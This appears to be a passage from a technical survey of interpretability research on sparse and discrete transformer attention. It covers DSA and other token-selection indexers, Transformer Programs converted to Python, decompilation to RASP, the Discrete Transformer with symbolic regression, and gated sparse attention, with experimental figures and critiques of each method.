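DeepSeek added DSA to a model already trained with full attention. It first froze the model and trained the indexer to reproduce the model's attention weights, summed over all heads. It then trained both together on 944 billion tokens with selection on. The indexer was still trained only to match the attention weights, and the rest of the model only to predict text. Accuracy stayed about the same. Because the indexer is trained to predict where attention would go, not which tokens change the answer, its choices are open to the same doubts as attention weights.

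The indexer also has to score every earlier token. In *LongCat Sparse Attention*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this took 90 percent of the time in each attention layer at a context of about a million tokens. They brought back blocks as a first step, so their indexer compares the query with a summary of each block, chooses the best blocks, and scores individual tokens only within those.

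### Whether the selected tokens explain the output

Zan and colleagues looked at which tokens their model selected in one prompt of about 6,000 tokens, with the block step switched off. The prompt had 78 nearly identical lines, each pairing one long code with another, followed by a question about one of the codes. In a late layer, the question's tokens selected an average of 58 percent of the relevant line, compared with 22 percent of the average line. Only 56 to 66 percent of the selected tokens were among the 2,048 that full attention weighted most highly, compared with about a third for a random choice, but the selected tokens carried 95 to 98 percent of the full attention weight. The indexer found the relevant line but also selected much irrelevant text. Zan and colleagues did not remove any tokens to see which ones the answer needed.

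A similar indexer in *LISA* (2026) mostly chose recent tokens, along with punctuation and the first tokens of the text. Transformers tend to attend to such tokens whatever the text is about, so the indexer's choices are poor evidence of why a model gave a particular answer. The paper examined only two examples and calls them illustrative.

*Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the choice of blocks changes the answer. The study added block selection to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These models were trained with full attention, so the results may not carry over to NSA or DSA.

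In the first experiment, Ren and colleagues kept the prompt the same but forced the model to read either a block with evidence for the correct answer or one with evidence for a wrong answer. Reading the wrong evidence favoured the wrong answer in 13 of 16 combinations of model, task and amount of selection, and had no significant effect in the other three. The largest effect raised the odds of the wrong answer against the right one about eightfold. Replaying the model's own selection changed no answers, so the replay itself did not cause the effect. This is good evidence that selected blocks influence outputs.

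It is less clear that models select blocks because they are useful. Ren and colleagues put three 128-token blocks into each prompt: one with the correct answer label, one with a wrong label, and one with only blank filler. On a value-lookup task, Qwen3-8B selected these blocks 75.8, 75.9 and 47.0 percent of the time, respectively, and Llama-3.1-8B selected them 75.0, 75.0 and 67.0 percent of the time. The models discarded either a quarter or half of all blocks, so random selection would keep a block about 62 percent of the time. Neither model selected the correct label more often than the wrong one, and Llama kept blank filler slightly more often than chance.

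Selection also doesn't determine how much a block matters. Ren and colleagues compared the wrong label's influence under selection and under full attention. Selection reduced that influence for some models and tasks and increased it for others, and their three planned tests found no consistent direction. They suggest that discarding blocks has opposing effects, because the remaining blocks get more attention but lose information they would have exchanged with the discarded ones.

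To support the second part, they cut one block off from all the others in a model with full attention, and its influence fell from 4.48 to zero on a logarithmic scale. Its influence had to be zero because the positions that produce the answer could no longer read the block. The experiment does not measure how much information blocks lose when a model discards only some of them.

Even a useful token may hold information that came from other tokens. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) tested a language model that had to copy a name or similar item from its prompt. The researchers stopped the surrounding tokens from attending to the name but left every other connection in place. In two of five types of prompt, late layers then attended much less to the name. One or two layers of attention were enough for the surrounding tokens to pick up the information the model needed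 for copying.

This kind of mixing can still happen when every layer selects tokens. In DSA, each of the 2,048 tokens that a position reads may have read 2,048 others in the layer below. That makes more than 4 million connections, so in principle two layers are enough for any token in a 128,000-token text to influence the last position. To trace an answer back to its sources, a person would have to follow the selections through every layer and work out what each token passed on.

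## Transformer Programs: a trained model rewritten as Python

In an ordinary transformer, information passes between tokens as vectors of hundreds of unnamed numbers. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers in which each part of the vector belongs to a named variable and each attention head follows a table of rules. They then automatically converted the trained model into a Python program that computes the same outputs.

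### RASP and Tracr

The method builds on RASP, a small programming language from *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021). In RASP, "select" marks the pairs of positions that meet a condition, and "aggregate" averages the values at the positions marked for each position. Together they correspond to an attention head. To reverse "hey", a program selects, for each position, the one equally far from the opposite end and copies its letter, which gives "yeh". Another operation counts the positions marked for each position, so marking equal letters in "hello" gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. Functions that act on each position separately correspond to the feed-forward network.

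People write RASP programs by hand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns such a program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers already know the resulting model's algorithm, so they can check whether an interpretability method recovers it. Friedman and colleagues wanted to go the other way, from trained weights to a program.

### Separate variables instead of superposition

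Neural networks can represent more features than their vectors have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a network stores three features in a vector of two numbers, using directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, a head that reads the second feature's direction gets −0.5 instead of 0. The network can filter out this interference, for example by ignoring negative values, but a person can't assign either number in the vector to a single feature.

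Tracr avoids superposition by reserving separate dimensions for each variable in the program. This is wasteful, as Lindner and colleagues showed by compressing their compiled models. One model, which computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", had 14 dimensions and worked about as well with 6. The compressed version mostly kept separate dimensions for the important variables, dropped some irrelevant ones, and stored the positions in overlapping directions. A compressed sorting model was also nearly perfect, but it encoded each token's target position differently, so the original program no longer described exactly how it worked.

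Transformer Programs keep the separate dimensions. A variable with k possible values takes up k numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. The model starts with two variables, the token and its position. Each head then adds its output as a new variable and leaves the existing ones unchanged. With L layers of H such heads, the residual stream has

(2 + L × H) × k

numbers at each position. A later head that reads one variable gets nothing from the others, and the variable's name shows which component wrote it.

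The drawback is that a token variable can be very large. In the translation system of Vaswani and colleagues, it would need about 37,000 numbers, compared with 512 for the whole vector. For ordinary text, Friedman and colleagues therefore describe each word by a few variables with fewer values. Their best program for finding names in news articles uses four variables with 32 values each, so many words share the same value of any one variable.

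### Heads that follow rule tables

Each head reads exactly one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It also has a rule table that gives one key value for every query value. The score for reading position i and candidate position j is

sᵢⱼ = 1 if the key at j equals rule(query at i), and 0 otherwise

The head copies the value variable from exactly one position. If several positions match, it uses the nearest, and if none match, it uses the first token in the sequence.

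Some heads count matching positions instead of copying from one. Each feed-forward layer is a lookup table that reads two variables and outputs a third, so with k = 8 a table for two ordinary variables has 64 entries. The last step is a linear classifier with real-valued weights, which uses all the variables to score each possible answer and selects the one with the highest score.

Training has to choose both the variables and the rules. A first-layer head with two variables to choose from and k = 10 has 2³ × 10¹⁰, or 80 billion, possible settings. Friedman and colleagues search these with Gumbel-softmax, lowering the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 during training, then keep the most probable option for each choice.

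### Which number followed this letter?

The paper's simplest program has two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward layers. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The model must output the number that followed the same letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For a1b2b2a, the answer is 1.

The first head uses position as both query and key, and token as value. Its rules make each position attend to the one before it, so it copies the preceding token. The second head uses the current token as the query and the first head's output as the key. Its rules match each letter with itself, so at an "a" it reads from a position right after an earlier "a".

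| Position | Token | First head's output | Second head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | start | start |
| 2 | 1 | a | start |
| 3 | b | 1 | start |
| 4 | 2 | b | start |
| 5 | b | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | b | start |
| 7 | a | 2 | 1 |

"Start" is the marker at position 0, which the second head reads when it finds no match. At position 7, the query is "a". The first head wrote "a" only at position 2, so the second head reads position 2 and copies its token, 1. Interpretability researchers call the second head an induction head and have found similar heads in ordinary language models.

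The program got every test sequence right. It contains one odd rule, which sends position 9 to position 0 instead of position 8. A person can check that this does not affect the lookup, because position 9 is the last in the sequence and always holds a letter.

An attention map could also show that the last position attends to the "1", but the program shows why the head selects that position and exactly what it copies. A person can also use the program to predict how the output changes with the input. If the "1" becomes a "3", the answer is 3, and if the first "a" becomes a "c", the answer is "unknown".

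### Accuracy on algorithms and text

Friedman and colleagues then tried seven tasks from Weiss and colleagues' work. Inputs had at most 16 tokens for the two bracket tasks, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, and at most 8 for the others. Accuracy is the share of output tokens that are correct. The line counts are for the programs after automatic shortening and exclude the classifier's weights.

| Task | Output | Accuracy (%) | Lines of Python |
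|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | The input backwards | 99.79 | 713 |
| Histogram | How often each token occurs | 100.0 | 160 |
| Double histogram | For each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often | 98.40 | 423 |
| Sort | The input in order | 99.83 | 635 |
| Most frequent | The distinct tokens, most common first | 75.69 | 666 |
| Dyck-1 | Whether the brackets so far are balanced, incomplete or invalid | 99.30 | 892 |
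| Dyck-2 | The same with two types of bracket | 99.09 | 733 |

Standard transformers did better on most of these tasks, except those involving histograms, where the built-in counting heads probably help. Both kinds of model got worse when Friedman and colleagues raised the vocabulary size and maximum length to 16, but Transformer Programs got worse much faster. In the hardest setting, they were more than 50 percentage points behind standard transformers.

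Token accuracy also makes partly correct answers look better than they are. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 of these models and counted an answer as correct only if every token was right. For the best model on the most-frequent task, this reduced accuracy from 82.9 to 16.5 percent. On adding one- or two-digit numbers, accuracy fell from 75.1 to 2.7 percent. Accuracy on the histogram and sorting tasks stayed at 100 percent, but even those programs failed on inputs missing from the test samples. Given six 3s to sort, one program changed the first to a 1.

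The constrained models performed better on text. One task was to find names of people, places and organisations in Reuters articles. The Transformer Program had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for a rule that gives each word its most common label. Nearly all the improvement over the standard transformer came from finding more of the names. The standard transformer was small and was trained on about 14,000 sentences, so the result doesn't show that the constraints would help a large pre-trained model.

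The results for classifying whole sentences are weaker evidence that rule-table attention suits language:

| Dataset | Word counts only | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Film reviews | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topics | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

A classifier that ignores word order did about as well as either transformer on film reviews and subjectivity, so these tasks reveal little about attention. Context clearly helped only in classifying question types, where the standard transformer scored three points higher than the Transformer Program.

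### What exact conversion makes readable

The Python program is functionally identical to the final model, because every rule table and lookup table is finite and the conversion writes out every entry. This meets the strictest standard for interpretability. A person can pause the program in a debugger at any line, read the variables and follow one decision from beginning to end.

Some parts of the programs are easy to understand. In a program for Dyck-2, one head copies the preceding bracket, and a lookup table outputs the value 13 if that bracket and the current one form a mismatched pair such as "(}". A head in the next layer searches for a 13, which passes the error on to later positions. In the program for finding names, one head copies a category of the preceding word. If that category is the one that includes "at" and "In", the score for "place" goes up.

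Other parts are correct mainly because of the statistics of short inputs. Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines with more than 99 percent accuracy. One of its heads searches for a 1 for the first two positions and a 4 for positions 3 to 6. Finding a 1 raises the score for writing 1 near the beginning. This is a sensible guess for a list of at most eight tokens, but it isn't a method of sorting. Weiss and colleagues' solution counts how many tokens are smaller than each token, then moves the token to that position. It needs only two layers and one head, while the best learned sorter had three layers of eight heads.

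The classifier adds the results of many such guesses, which makes it hard to see a general method. Lee and colleagues traced an error in a 2,145-line program for the most-frequent task, with 96 heads and lookup tables. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. At the second position, it correctly counted four 4s. The classifier's weights for that count subtracted 8.6 from the score for "3" but only 1.4 from the score for "4". All the other variables together had given the two answers nearly equal scores, 15.9 and 15.8, so "4" scored higher. This explains how the error arose on this input but not why training produced those weights, and Lee and colleagues could not recover the program's overall ranking method.

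Reading the code was more useful when the fault was simple. A histogram program with a perfect test score returned 6 at every position when the input was seven copies of "4". Its counting head correctly found seven, but the classifier had no label "7" because 7 was never a correct output in the training data. Lee and colleagues added examples with high counts and retrained the model five times. All five versions were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

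The code led Lee and colleagues to the missing label, but they didn't need the code for the final check, which was to test the model on every input. That works for any model with few enough possible inputs, whether or not its weights are readable. They also ran an automatic solver that uses logic to search for errors. On double histogram, the solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of seven tokens and had not finished after eight hours for inputs of eight.

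### Why training misses simple programs

Friedman and colleagues believe that the main obstacle is optimisation. For many tasks, a person can write a perfect program within the constraints, but training doesn't find it. They studied this on the task of reversing strings of up to 16 tokens. In a two-layer solution, the first head finds the end of the string and so obtains its length, the feed-forward layer subtracts the current position from the length, and the second head copies the token at the resulting position.

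They set some parts of the model to this solution before training and left the rest random. The feed-forward layer's internal weights and the final classifier always started at random.

| Additional parts that started at random | Accuracy in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| Variables that the feed-forward layer reads | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| First head's rule table | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
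| Variables that the first head reads | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| Second head's rule table | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| Variables that the second head reads | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| All of these | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |

Friedman and colleagues conclude that training fails if even one attention component starts at random. The evidence clearly supports this for three of the four components, but the claim is too strong for the first head's rule table, where one run reached 99.1 percent. Training probably fails because the parts depend on each other. The second head cannot use a calculated position until the earlier parts supply one, and the earlier parts get little training signal until the second head uses their output.

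Lee and colleagues found that training can also go wrong when the model comes to rely on the soft mixtures it uses early on. One addition model got 90.5 percent of complete answers right at this stage, but a program extracted from the same saved weights got 14.2 percent right. Lowering the temperature gradually worked better, but accuracy still ended at 56.1 percent. On double histogram, five models that differed only in their random seed all exceeded 99.8 percent while their choices were soft, but their final scores were 32, 92, 77, 97 and 100 percent. The Python program describes the final discrete model exactly, but it can describe the earlier soft model very poorly.

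The building blocks also cause some of the difficulty. A rule table links each query value to a single key value, so it can't directly express "all smaller values", which the short sorting solution requires. Friedman and colleagues tried allowing several key values per query, but accuracy was similar and the programs were harder to understand. For the most-frequent task, Lee and colleagues' handwritten solution uses a lookup table whose size grows roughly as N to the power V, for inputs of length N with V different tokens. That is about 260,000 entries for N = 8 and V = 6. They do not claim that this is the smallest solution, but the table's size suggests that better training alone may not produce a short program for this task.

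### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to improve both the training and the building blocks. Their first change is to the way choices become discrete. Training starts with Gumbel-softmax and moves gradually to sparsemax with the same kind of random noise. The second change mixes rule-table attention with attention based on continuous scores:

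attention = g × rule-table attention + (1 − g) × score-based attention

A small network sets g between 0 and 1 based on how much the rule-table attention differs from a reference pattern. The third change adds positional information to the values that the counting heads sum.

The clearest improvement was on double histogram, where accuracy rose from 66.8 percent when Lai-Dang and colleagues retrained the original method to 91.8 percent with their new one. That is still below the 98.4 percent the original method reached in the 2023 experiments. On the most-frequent task, accuracy rose from 76.4 to 80.8 percent. Sorting accuracy fell slightly, from 99.98 to 99.86 percent, as did the F1 score for finding names, from 75.8 to 75.1. The new method also did poorly on larger inputs, reversing strings with 59.4 percent accuracy when the vocabulary size and maximum length were both 16.

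The programs became shorter on every task. The most-frequent program went from 1,334 lines to 894 and the question-type program from 5,520 to 827, though Lai-Dang and colleagues count lines differently from Friedman and colleagues. A shorter program isn't necessarily clearer. The old double-histogram program had a separate rule for nearly every position. In one of the new ones, a rule sends positions 0, 3 and 4 to position 7, and positions 1, 2 and 5 to position 6. The new rules are quicker to read, but their connection with counting is no more obvious.

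The second change may also prevent exact conversion. If g is 0.8, a fifth of the attention follows continuous scores that are not in the rule table. Lai-Dang and colleagues describe the extraction as largely unchanged, and their example programs contain only rule tables. Unless the scores no longer affect attention by the end of training, such a program only approximates the model. Friedman and colleagues warned of a similar problem with learned numerical inputs, because a lookup table can't list every value of a continuous variable.

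In an independent test, Lee and colleagues implemented the adaptive method themselves and trained it on the most-frequent task. Its token accuracy averaged 65.0 percent over five runs, compared with 81.8 percent for the original method. They also used a larger model than Lai-Dang and colleagues, so differences in implementation may explain some of the gap.

### Programs from ordinary transformers

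Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, avoid the training problem by keeping the training procedure unchanged. They translate a small standard transformer with soft attention into a variant of RASP that also uses soft attention. The translation is exact if the model's rescaling steps can be replaced with linear ones. The translated program has a separate variable for every route through the network, so it separates information that the model stores together.

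The Python program is at first far too long to read. For a model with four layers of four heads each that finds the most common token in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then remove lines that have little effect on the output and, where they can, replace learned matrices with simple conditions such as "key equals query". In this example, three lines remained, which compute how often each token occurs and output the most frequent one.

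Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the shortened program gives the same answer as the model on at least 90 percent of inputs. For eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules, some model could handle inputs longer than those in training. Extraction succeeded on all eight of these tasks and nine of these languages. It failed on the three tasks and three languages for which no model could handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models in these cases rely on tangled shortcuts for which no short program exists.

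One extracted program copies a string in which no token repeats. It first records the preceding token at each position, then finds the position whose recorded token matches the current token and copies the token at that position. This is the same two-step lookup as in the a1b2b2a program, but it comes from a model without rule tables or hard attention, so a readable program doesn't require discrete attention during training.

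A Transformer Program is guaranteed to match its model on every input, but one of these shortened programs may differ from its model on up to one input in ten. Some also keep learned functions that a person has to interpret by trying examples. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model, but suggest that parts of one might be extractable for particular tasks.

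## The Discrete Transformer: recovering formulas from weights

Transformer Programs convert exactly to Python, but the code often runs to hundreds of lines, and its lookup tables cannot list every value of a continuous variable. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) instead built the Discrete Transformer, whose parts are simple enough to describe from their inputs and outputs. They then searched for a short rule or formula that reproduces what each part does.

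The idea comes from work on recurrent networks. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on 62 small tasks with lists of numbers and automatically converted the networks for 32 of those tasks into correct Python programs. Their method, MIPS, searches for clusters in a network's hidden vectors and replaces them with whole numbers or bits. For example, if a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, it equals 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 or 5, so the program can store those whole numbers instead. MIPS then searches for formulas that describe how the numbers change from one step to the next.

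### One number per variable

In the Discrete Transformer, the residual stream at each position is a list of variables, each a single number. The list starts with the input, and every component adds a new variable. This avoids superposition, as in Transformer Programs, but here a variable can take any value, such as 3.7. A model with one input, one layer, two attention heads and two small networks ends up with five numbers at each position.

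Attention only moves numbers between positions. A head compares a query number with key numbers at other positions, picks one position and copies a number from it unchanged. Single numbers work poorly in a dot product, so the head first turns each query and key into a vector. It has a learned vector for each of several points on the number line, and it represents a number by blending the vectors for the two nearest points. With points at 0 and 10, the value 3 becomes 0.7 of the vector for 0 plus 0.3 of the vector for 10. The head also adds a learned bonus or penalty for each distance between positions, so it can learn, for example, to read the previous token whatever its value.

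Small feed-forward networks do the arithmetic. Each one normally picks two variables at the same position, u₁ and u₂, and computes one new number:

o = W₂ σ(W₁u + b₁) + b₂

Here u is the pair of numbers, the W and b are learned, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The model's output is a weighted sum of all the variables at the final layer.

Training has to settle which variables each component reads and which position each head copies from. Zhang and colleagues use the blend of Gumbel-softmax and noisy sparsemax that Lai-Dang and colleagues introduced, and lower the temperature T from 10 to 0.1:

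choice = (1 − α) × softmax sample + α × sparsemax sample, with α = (10 − T) / 9.9

The temperature falls by a constant factor at each step, so it reaches 1 halfway through, when sparsemax already makes up 91 percent of the blend.

The error usually fell while the choices were still soft, and the gap between the soft model and its all-or-nothing version closed slightly later. Larger models needed more time. For a model with four layers, each with four heads and four small networks, extending the schedule from 25 to 100 epochs reduced the training error on a simulated spring from 0.0037 to 0.0000004.

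### Extracting a program

Zhang and colleagues do not try to turn a head's weights into a formula. They run the model on validation data, record where each head reads, and test for two patterns:

- Fixed offset: the head reads from the same distance back nearly every time, such as one position earlier.
- Windowed maximum or minimum: the head reads the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. If the last three are 4, 9 and 2, a head that follows the maximum reads the 9.

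Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits pairs of inputs and outputs collected from each small network. The tool used, PySR, keeps a population of candidate formulas, alters and recombines them, and favours those that are both accurate and short. Each network has only two inputs, which keeps the search manageable.

The procedure then builds the program backwards from the output. It discards variables with very small weights in the final sum, replaces each remaining variable with its rule or formula, and does the same for the variables in that formula until only inputs are left. Extraction takes from a few minutes to several tens of minutes per model.

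### Two-bit parity, step by step

In one task, the model must output 1 if exactly one of the current bit x(t) and the previous bit x(t−1) is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the trained model, both heads turned out to copy the previous bit, so one of them was redundant. Symbolic regression gave this formula for a small network:

m = 3.57 × (x(t−1) − 0.41) × (x(t) − 0.41) − 0.61

Adding together the weights of the two identical heads, the output is

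y(t) = −0.56m + 0.17x(t) + 0.17x(t−1)

Multiplying this out gives about 0.99x(t) + 0.99x(t−1) − 2.00x(t)x(t−1) + 0.01. The published coefficients are rounded to two decimals, and Zhang and colleagues simplify the expression to

y(t) = x(t) + x(t−1) − 2x(t)x(t−1)

There are only four possible inputs:

| x(t−1) | x(t) | m | Output with rounded coefficients | Simplified formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
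| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0 |

The formula is right at all four points that occur in the data, but this doesn't mean that the small network multiplies. A ReLU network can only compute piecewise linear functions, so it cannot compute a product over a continuous range. Its output matches the product at those four points and may differ everywhere else.

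The formula for the AND of two bits, a and b, makes this clearer. A person would write ab, but the extracted program amounts to

0.48a + 0.49b + 0.076 × (3.28(a − 0.49)/(b − 0.52) − 3.06)

This gives 0, 0, 0 and 1 to within 0.01 on the four inputs. It would also become enormous near b = 0.52, which no ReLU network would do.

### Running totals with one-position heads

A head that reads one position can still help the model compute a running sum, which depends on every number so far, because the task supplies the model's earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues treat tasks of this kind as language modelling, in which the model predicts each output from the inputs and the earlier outputs.

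The extracted program for the running sum has one head with a fixed offset of 9 and no arithmetic except the final addition:

output = current number + number nine positions back

The offset makes sense if the sequence holds ten inputs followed by their running sums. Suppose the inputs begin 3, 5, 2, so the running sums begin 3, 8, 10. At the position of the 8, the current number is the sum so far, and the number nine positions back is the next input, 2. Adding them gives the next sum, 10. The head doesn't have to gather the earlier inputs because the 8 already includes them.

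Running parity becomes the two-bit problem again:

y(t) = y(t−1) + x(t) − 2y(t−1)x(t)

For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 this gives 1, 1, 0, 1. The task is much easier than finding the parity of a whole string from the bits alone, the problem theorists study. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether the earlier outputs used at test time are the correct ones or the model's own. If they are correct, a mistake at one step cannot affect the next, and the reported accuracy measures single steps.

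The extracted rule also depends on the length of the list. With twelve inputs, nine positions back from the 8 is the fifth number in the list, not the third. The program therefore correctly describes a model for lists of ten, but it is not a general method for adding up a list.

### Results, and the tasks left out

On 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 after rounding. On the other four, they scored 0.99 for binary addition, 0.98 for checking balanced brackets, 0.67 for dividing a binary number by three (div_3) and 0.02 for simulating motion in a magnetic field (magnetic).

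In the two worst cases, the errors seem to come from the trained transformers, which had not learned the tasks, rather than from extraction. On div_3, the extracted program's root mean squared error (RMSE) was 0.469, which is the square root of the trained model's squared error of 0.220. On magnetic, the program's RMSE of about 10.6 also matches the model's. Michaud and colleagues had trained recurrent networks that learned both tasks, since they kept only tasks that their networks learned perfectly, but MIPS could not extract a program for either.

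Supplying earlier outputs does not help with long division, because each step needs the remainder from the step before and the output contains only digits of the quotient. For example, the quotient so far is 00 after the binary digits 01 and also after 10, but if the next input digit is 0, the next quotient digit is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The remainder can depend on all the earlier digits, but the model for this task had one layer with two heads, so it could copy from only two other positions.

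The Discrete Transformer's clearest advantage over MIPS is in handling continuous quantities. MIPS has to convert hidden states into whole numbers or bits, and Michaud and colleagues report that it failed on three tasks involving the most frequent number because the networks had stored information in continuous variables. Zhang and colleagues added five tasks with decimal values: an exponential moving average, the height of a falling object, linear and quadratic declines, and a damped oscillator. The RMSE ranged from 0.0000004 for the moving average to 0.009 for the falling object.

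The high success rate on the other tasks is partly due to how Zhang and colleagues chose them. They left out tasks whose correct rule PySR's standard operators cannot express, such as recognising a palindrome. Their comparison includes only 22 of the original 62 tasks. MIPS had solved 19 of those 22, but only 13 of the other 40. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the method can handle, or even detect, an algorithm that does not fit a short formula. That matters if the aim is to find unknown algorithms, because nobody can check in advance whether the right rule is expressible.

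Some of the missing tasks also seem to meet the stated condition. For example, the running maximum is the larger of the previous output and the new number, and Zhang and colleagues extract a formula for the larger of two numbers elsewhere. Their comparison includes the maximum and minimum of the last two numbers and reports perfect accuracy for MIPS on both. Neither task is among the original 62, which instead include the running maximum and minimum, and MIPS failed on those. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box*, marks only two tasks as ones MIPS is not expected to solve, palindromes and dithering (reducing an image to black and white).

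Parity of three bits was also missing from the main comparison, but Zhang and colleagues used it to test how many inputs each small network should have. With two inputs, the RMSE was 0.469, hardly better than always answering one half. With three inputs, it was 0.000003. They explain that the task needs three bits to interact, but their two-layer model could have solved it with two-input networks by computing the parity of two bits in the first layer and combining it with the third in the second layer. As with Transformer Programs, the search failed to find a solution that the constraints allowed.

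### A fitted formula and an exact conversion

Friedman and colleagues convert the trained model exactly, so their code is guaranteed to match it on every input. Zhang and colleagues criticise such code for only simulating low-level operations and not revealing the algorithm. Their own programs are shorter. The smallest successful models for two-bit parity gave 25 lines, most of which set up arrays. But a fitted formula is an approximation, and the evidence for it is a small error on the data tested.

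The div_3 figures suggest that this error measures the distance from the correct answers, not from the network's outputs. When both the network and the program are nearly perfect, they must agree on the tested inputs. A small error guarantees nothing about inputs outside the test data.

The program for adding numbers modulo 3, for example, adds the previous remainder to the new number and applies a formula that has two divisions but nothing that corresponds to taking a remainder. For sums from 0 to 4, the published coefficients give the correct remainders, 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1, to within about 0.01. Those are the only possible sums if the inputs are 0, 1 or 2. For a sum of 5, the formula gives about 1.3 instead of 2.

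Huang and colleagues also produce short programs, but because they start from an exact rewriting of the network, they can tell where a shortened program departs from the model. Michaud and colleagues used the verification language Dafny to prove that an extracted program for adding binary numbers is correct for numbers of any length, but the proof does not apply to the network the program came from.

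Researchers have also fitted formulas to parts of ordinary networks. *SymTorch* (2026) describes a general tool for doing this, also based on PySR, which recovered the forces between pairs of bodies from a network trained on their motion. In language models, replacing one to seven feed-forward layers with formulas made processing 2 to 19 percent faster, but this doesn't show whether a person could understand the layers from their formulas.

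### Steering the algorithm

Several algorithms can solve the same task, and Zhang and colleagues found that they could influence which one the model learned by changing the architecture. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the model normally copies the previous number and uses a small network to compute

max = x(t−1) + ReLU(x(t) − x(t−1))

For the numbers 4 and then 9, this is 4 + 5. When the researchers removed all the small networks, the model could no longer do this arithmetic. Its heads instead learned the windowed maximum and read the 9 directly.

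They also steered the model by hiding information. In the spring task, the position of an object depends on its two previous positions and an outside force x(t):

y(t) = y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t)

When the researchers stopped the model from reading y(t−1) and y(t−2), it learned a different rule:

y(t) = −y(t−3) + x(t) + x(t−1)

The two are equivalent. Writing y(t−1) as y(t−2) − y(t−3) + x(t−1) and substituting it into the original rule gives the new one.

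A model may also settle on an unusual rule without any steering. For an object under gravity, the direct rule is y(t) = 2y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t) − 1. Multiplying out the published program gives

y(t) = 1.5y(t−1) − 0.5y(t−3) + x(t) + 0.5x(t−1) − 1.5

This is also correct, by a similar substitution, but a physicist would hardly recognise it. Accuracy cannot distinguish between rules that produce the same outputs, but the pattern tests can show which one a model uses because they record which positions the heads attend to. The test results are good evidence that the extracted programs describe the model's information flow, even where the fitted arithmetic is only a substitute for the model's own.

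### Heads without a pattern and the limits of the design

A few heads fit neither pattern. Zhang and colleagues describe these as noise or redundancy, which the architecture makes easy to check. In the model for AND, one head had disordered attention, but neither the later components nor the final sum used its variable. In an ordinary transformer, a head adds its output to a shared vector, so it is much harder to show that nothing uses that output.

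Passing a pattern test is less conclusive. A head counts as having a fixed offset if its average attention on one distance exceeds a threshold, so the extracted rule may leave out occasional exceptions. The tests can also detect only patterns that researchers think to look for. For a task that required looking up a value by its key, Zhang and colleagues added a test for heads that match equal keys. For a running average, they kept soft attention and treated averaging as a new operation. Both extracted programs were accurate, but the researchers knew what each task required.

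Extra components make the programs harder to read. With four layers, four heads per layer and four small networks per layer, the spring program had 96 lines, many of them for parts that did the same job. A penalty on the final weights reduced it to 34 lines with little loss of accuracy. But too few components make a task impossible. The spring rule combines three numbers from different positions, and one-layer models with a single head failed in every run, while those with two heads always succeeded.

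Zhang and colleagues write that their model "intentionally trades expressivity for interpretability". Each head copies one number and each small network combines only a few, so a calculation that draws on many positions may need more layers as the input grows. Their standard models had one or two layers and took lists of ten numbers as input, and the researchers leave larger models and more complex programs to future work.

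## Making a trained language model's attention sparse

The Discrete Transformer is trained from scratch on short lists of numbers. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead started from two existing language models, GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, and retrained them until their attention used less than 1 percent of its edges. The models still predict text almost as well as before, and fewer heads and edges account for each behaviour the researchers examined.

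### A gate on every attention edge

The method comes from Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*. Their transformer predicts how the objects in a scene will move, with one token for each object, and they wanted its attention to show which objects influence which. They gave every attention edge an on/off gate:

Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), and 0 otherwise

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The gate then multiplies the ordinary attention weight:

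outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Suppose the queries and keys have length 4, and the dot products for three tokens are 4, −2 and −6. Softmax gives the tokens weights of 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006. The tokens' gates open with probabilities 0.98, 0.12 and 0.002. In most draws only the first gate opens, and the output is 0.946 times the first token's value vector. If no gate opens, the head attends to no token, which softmax alone does not allow.

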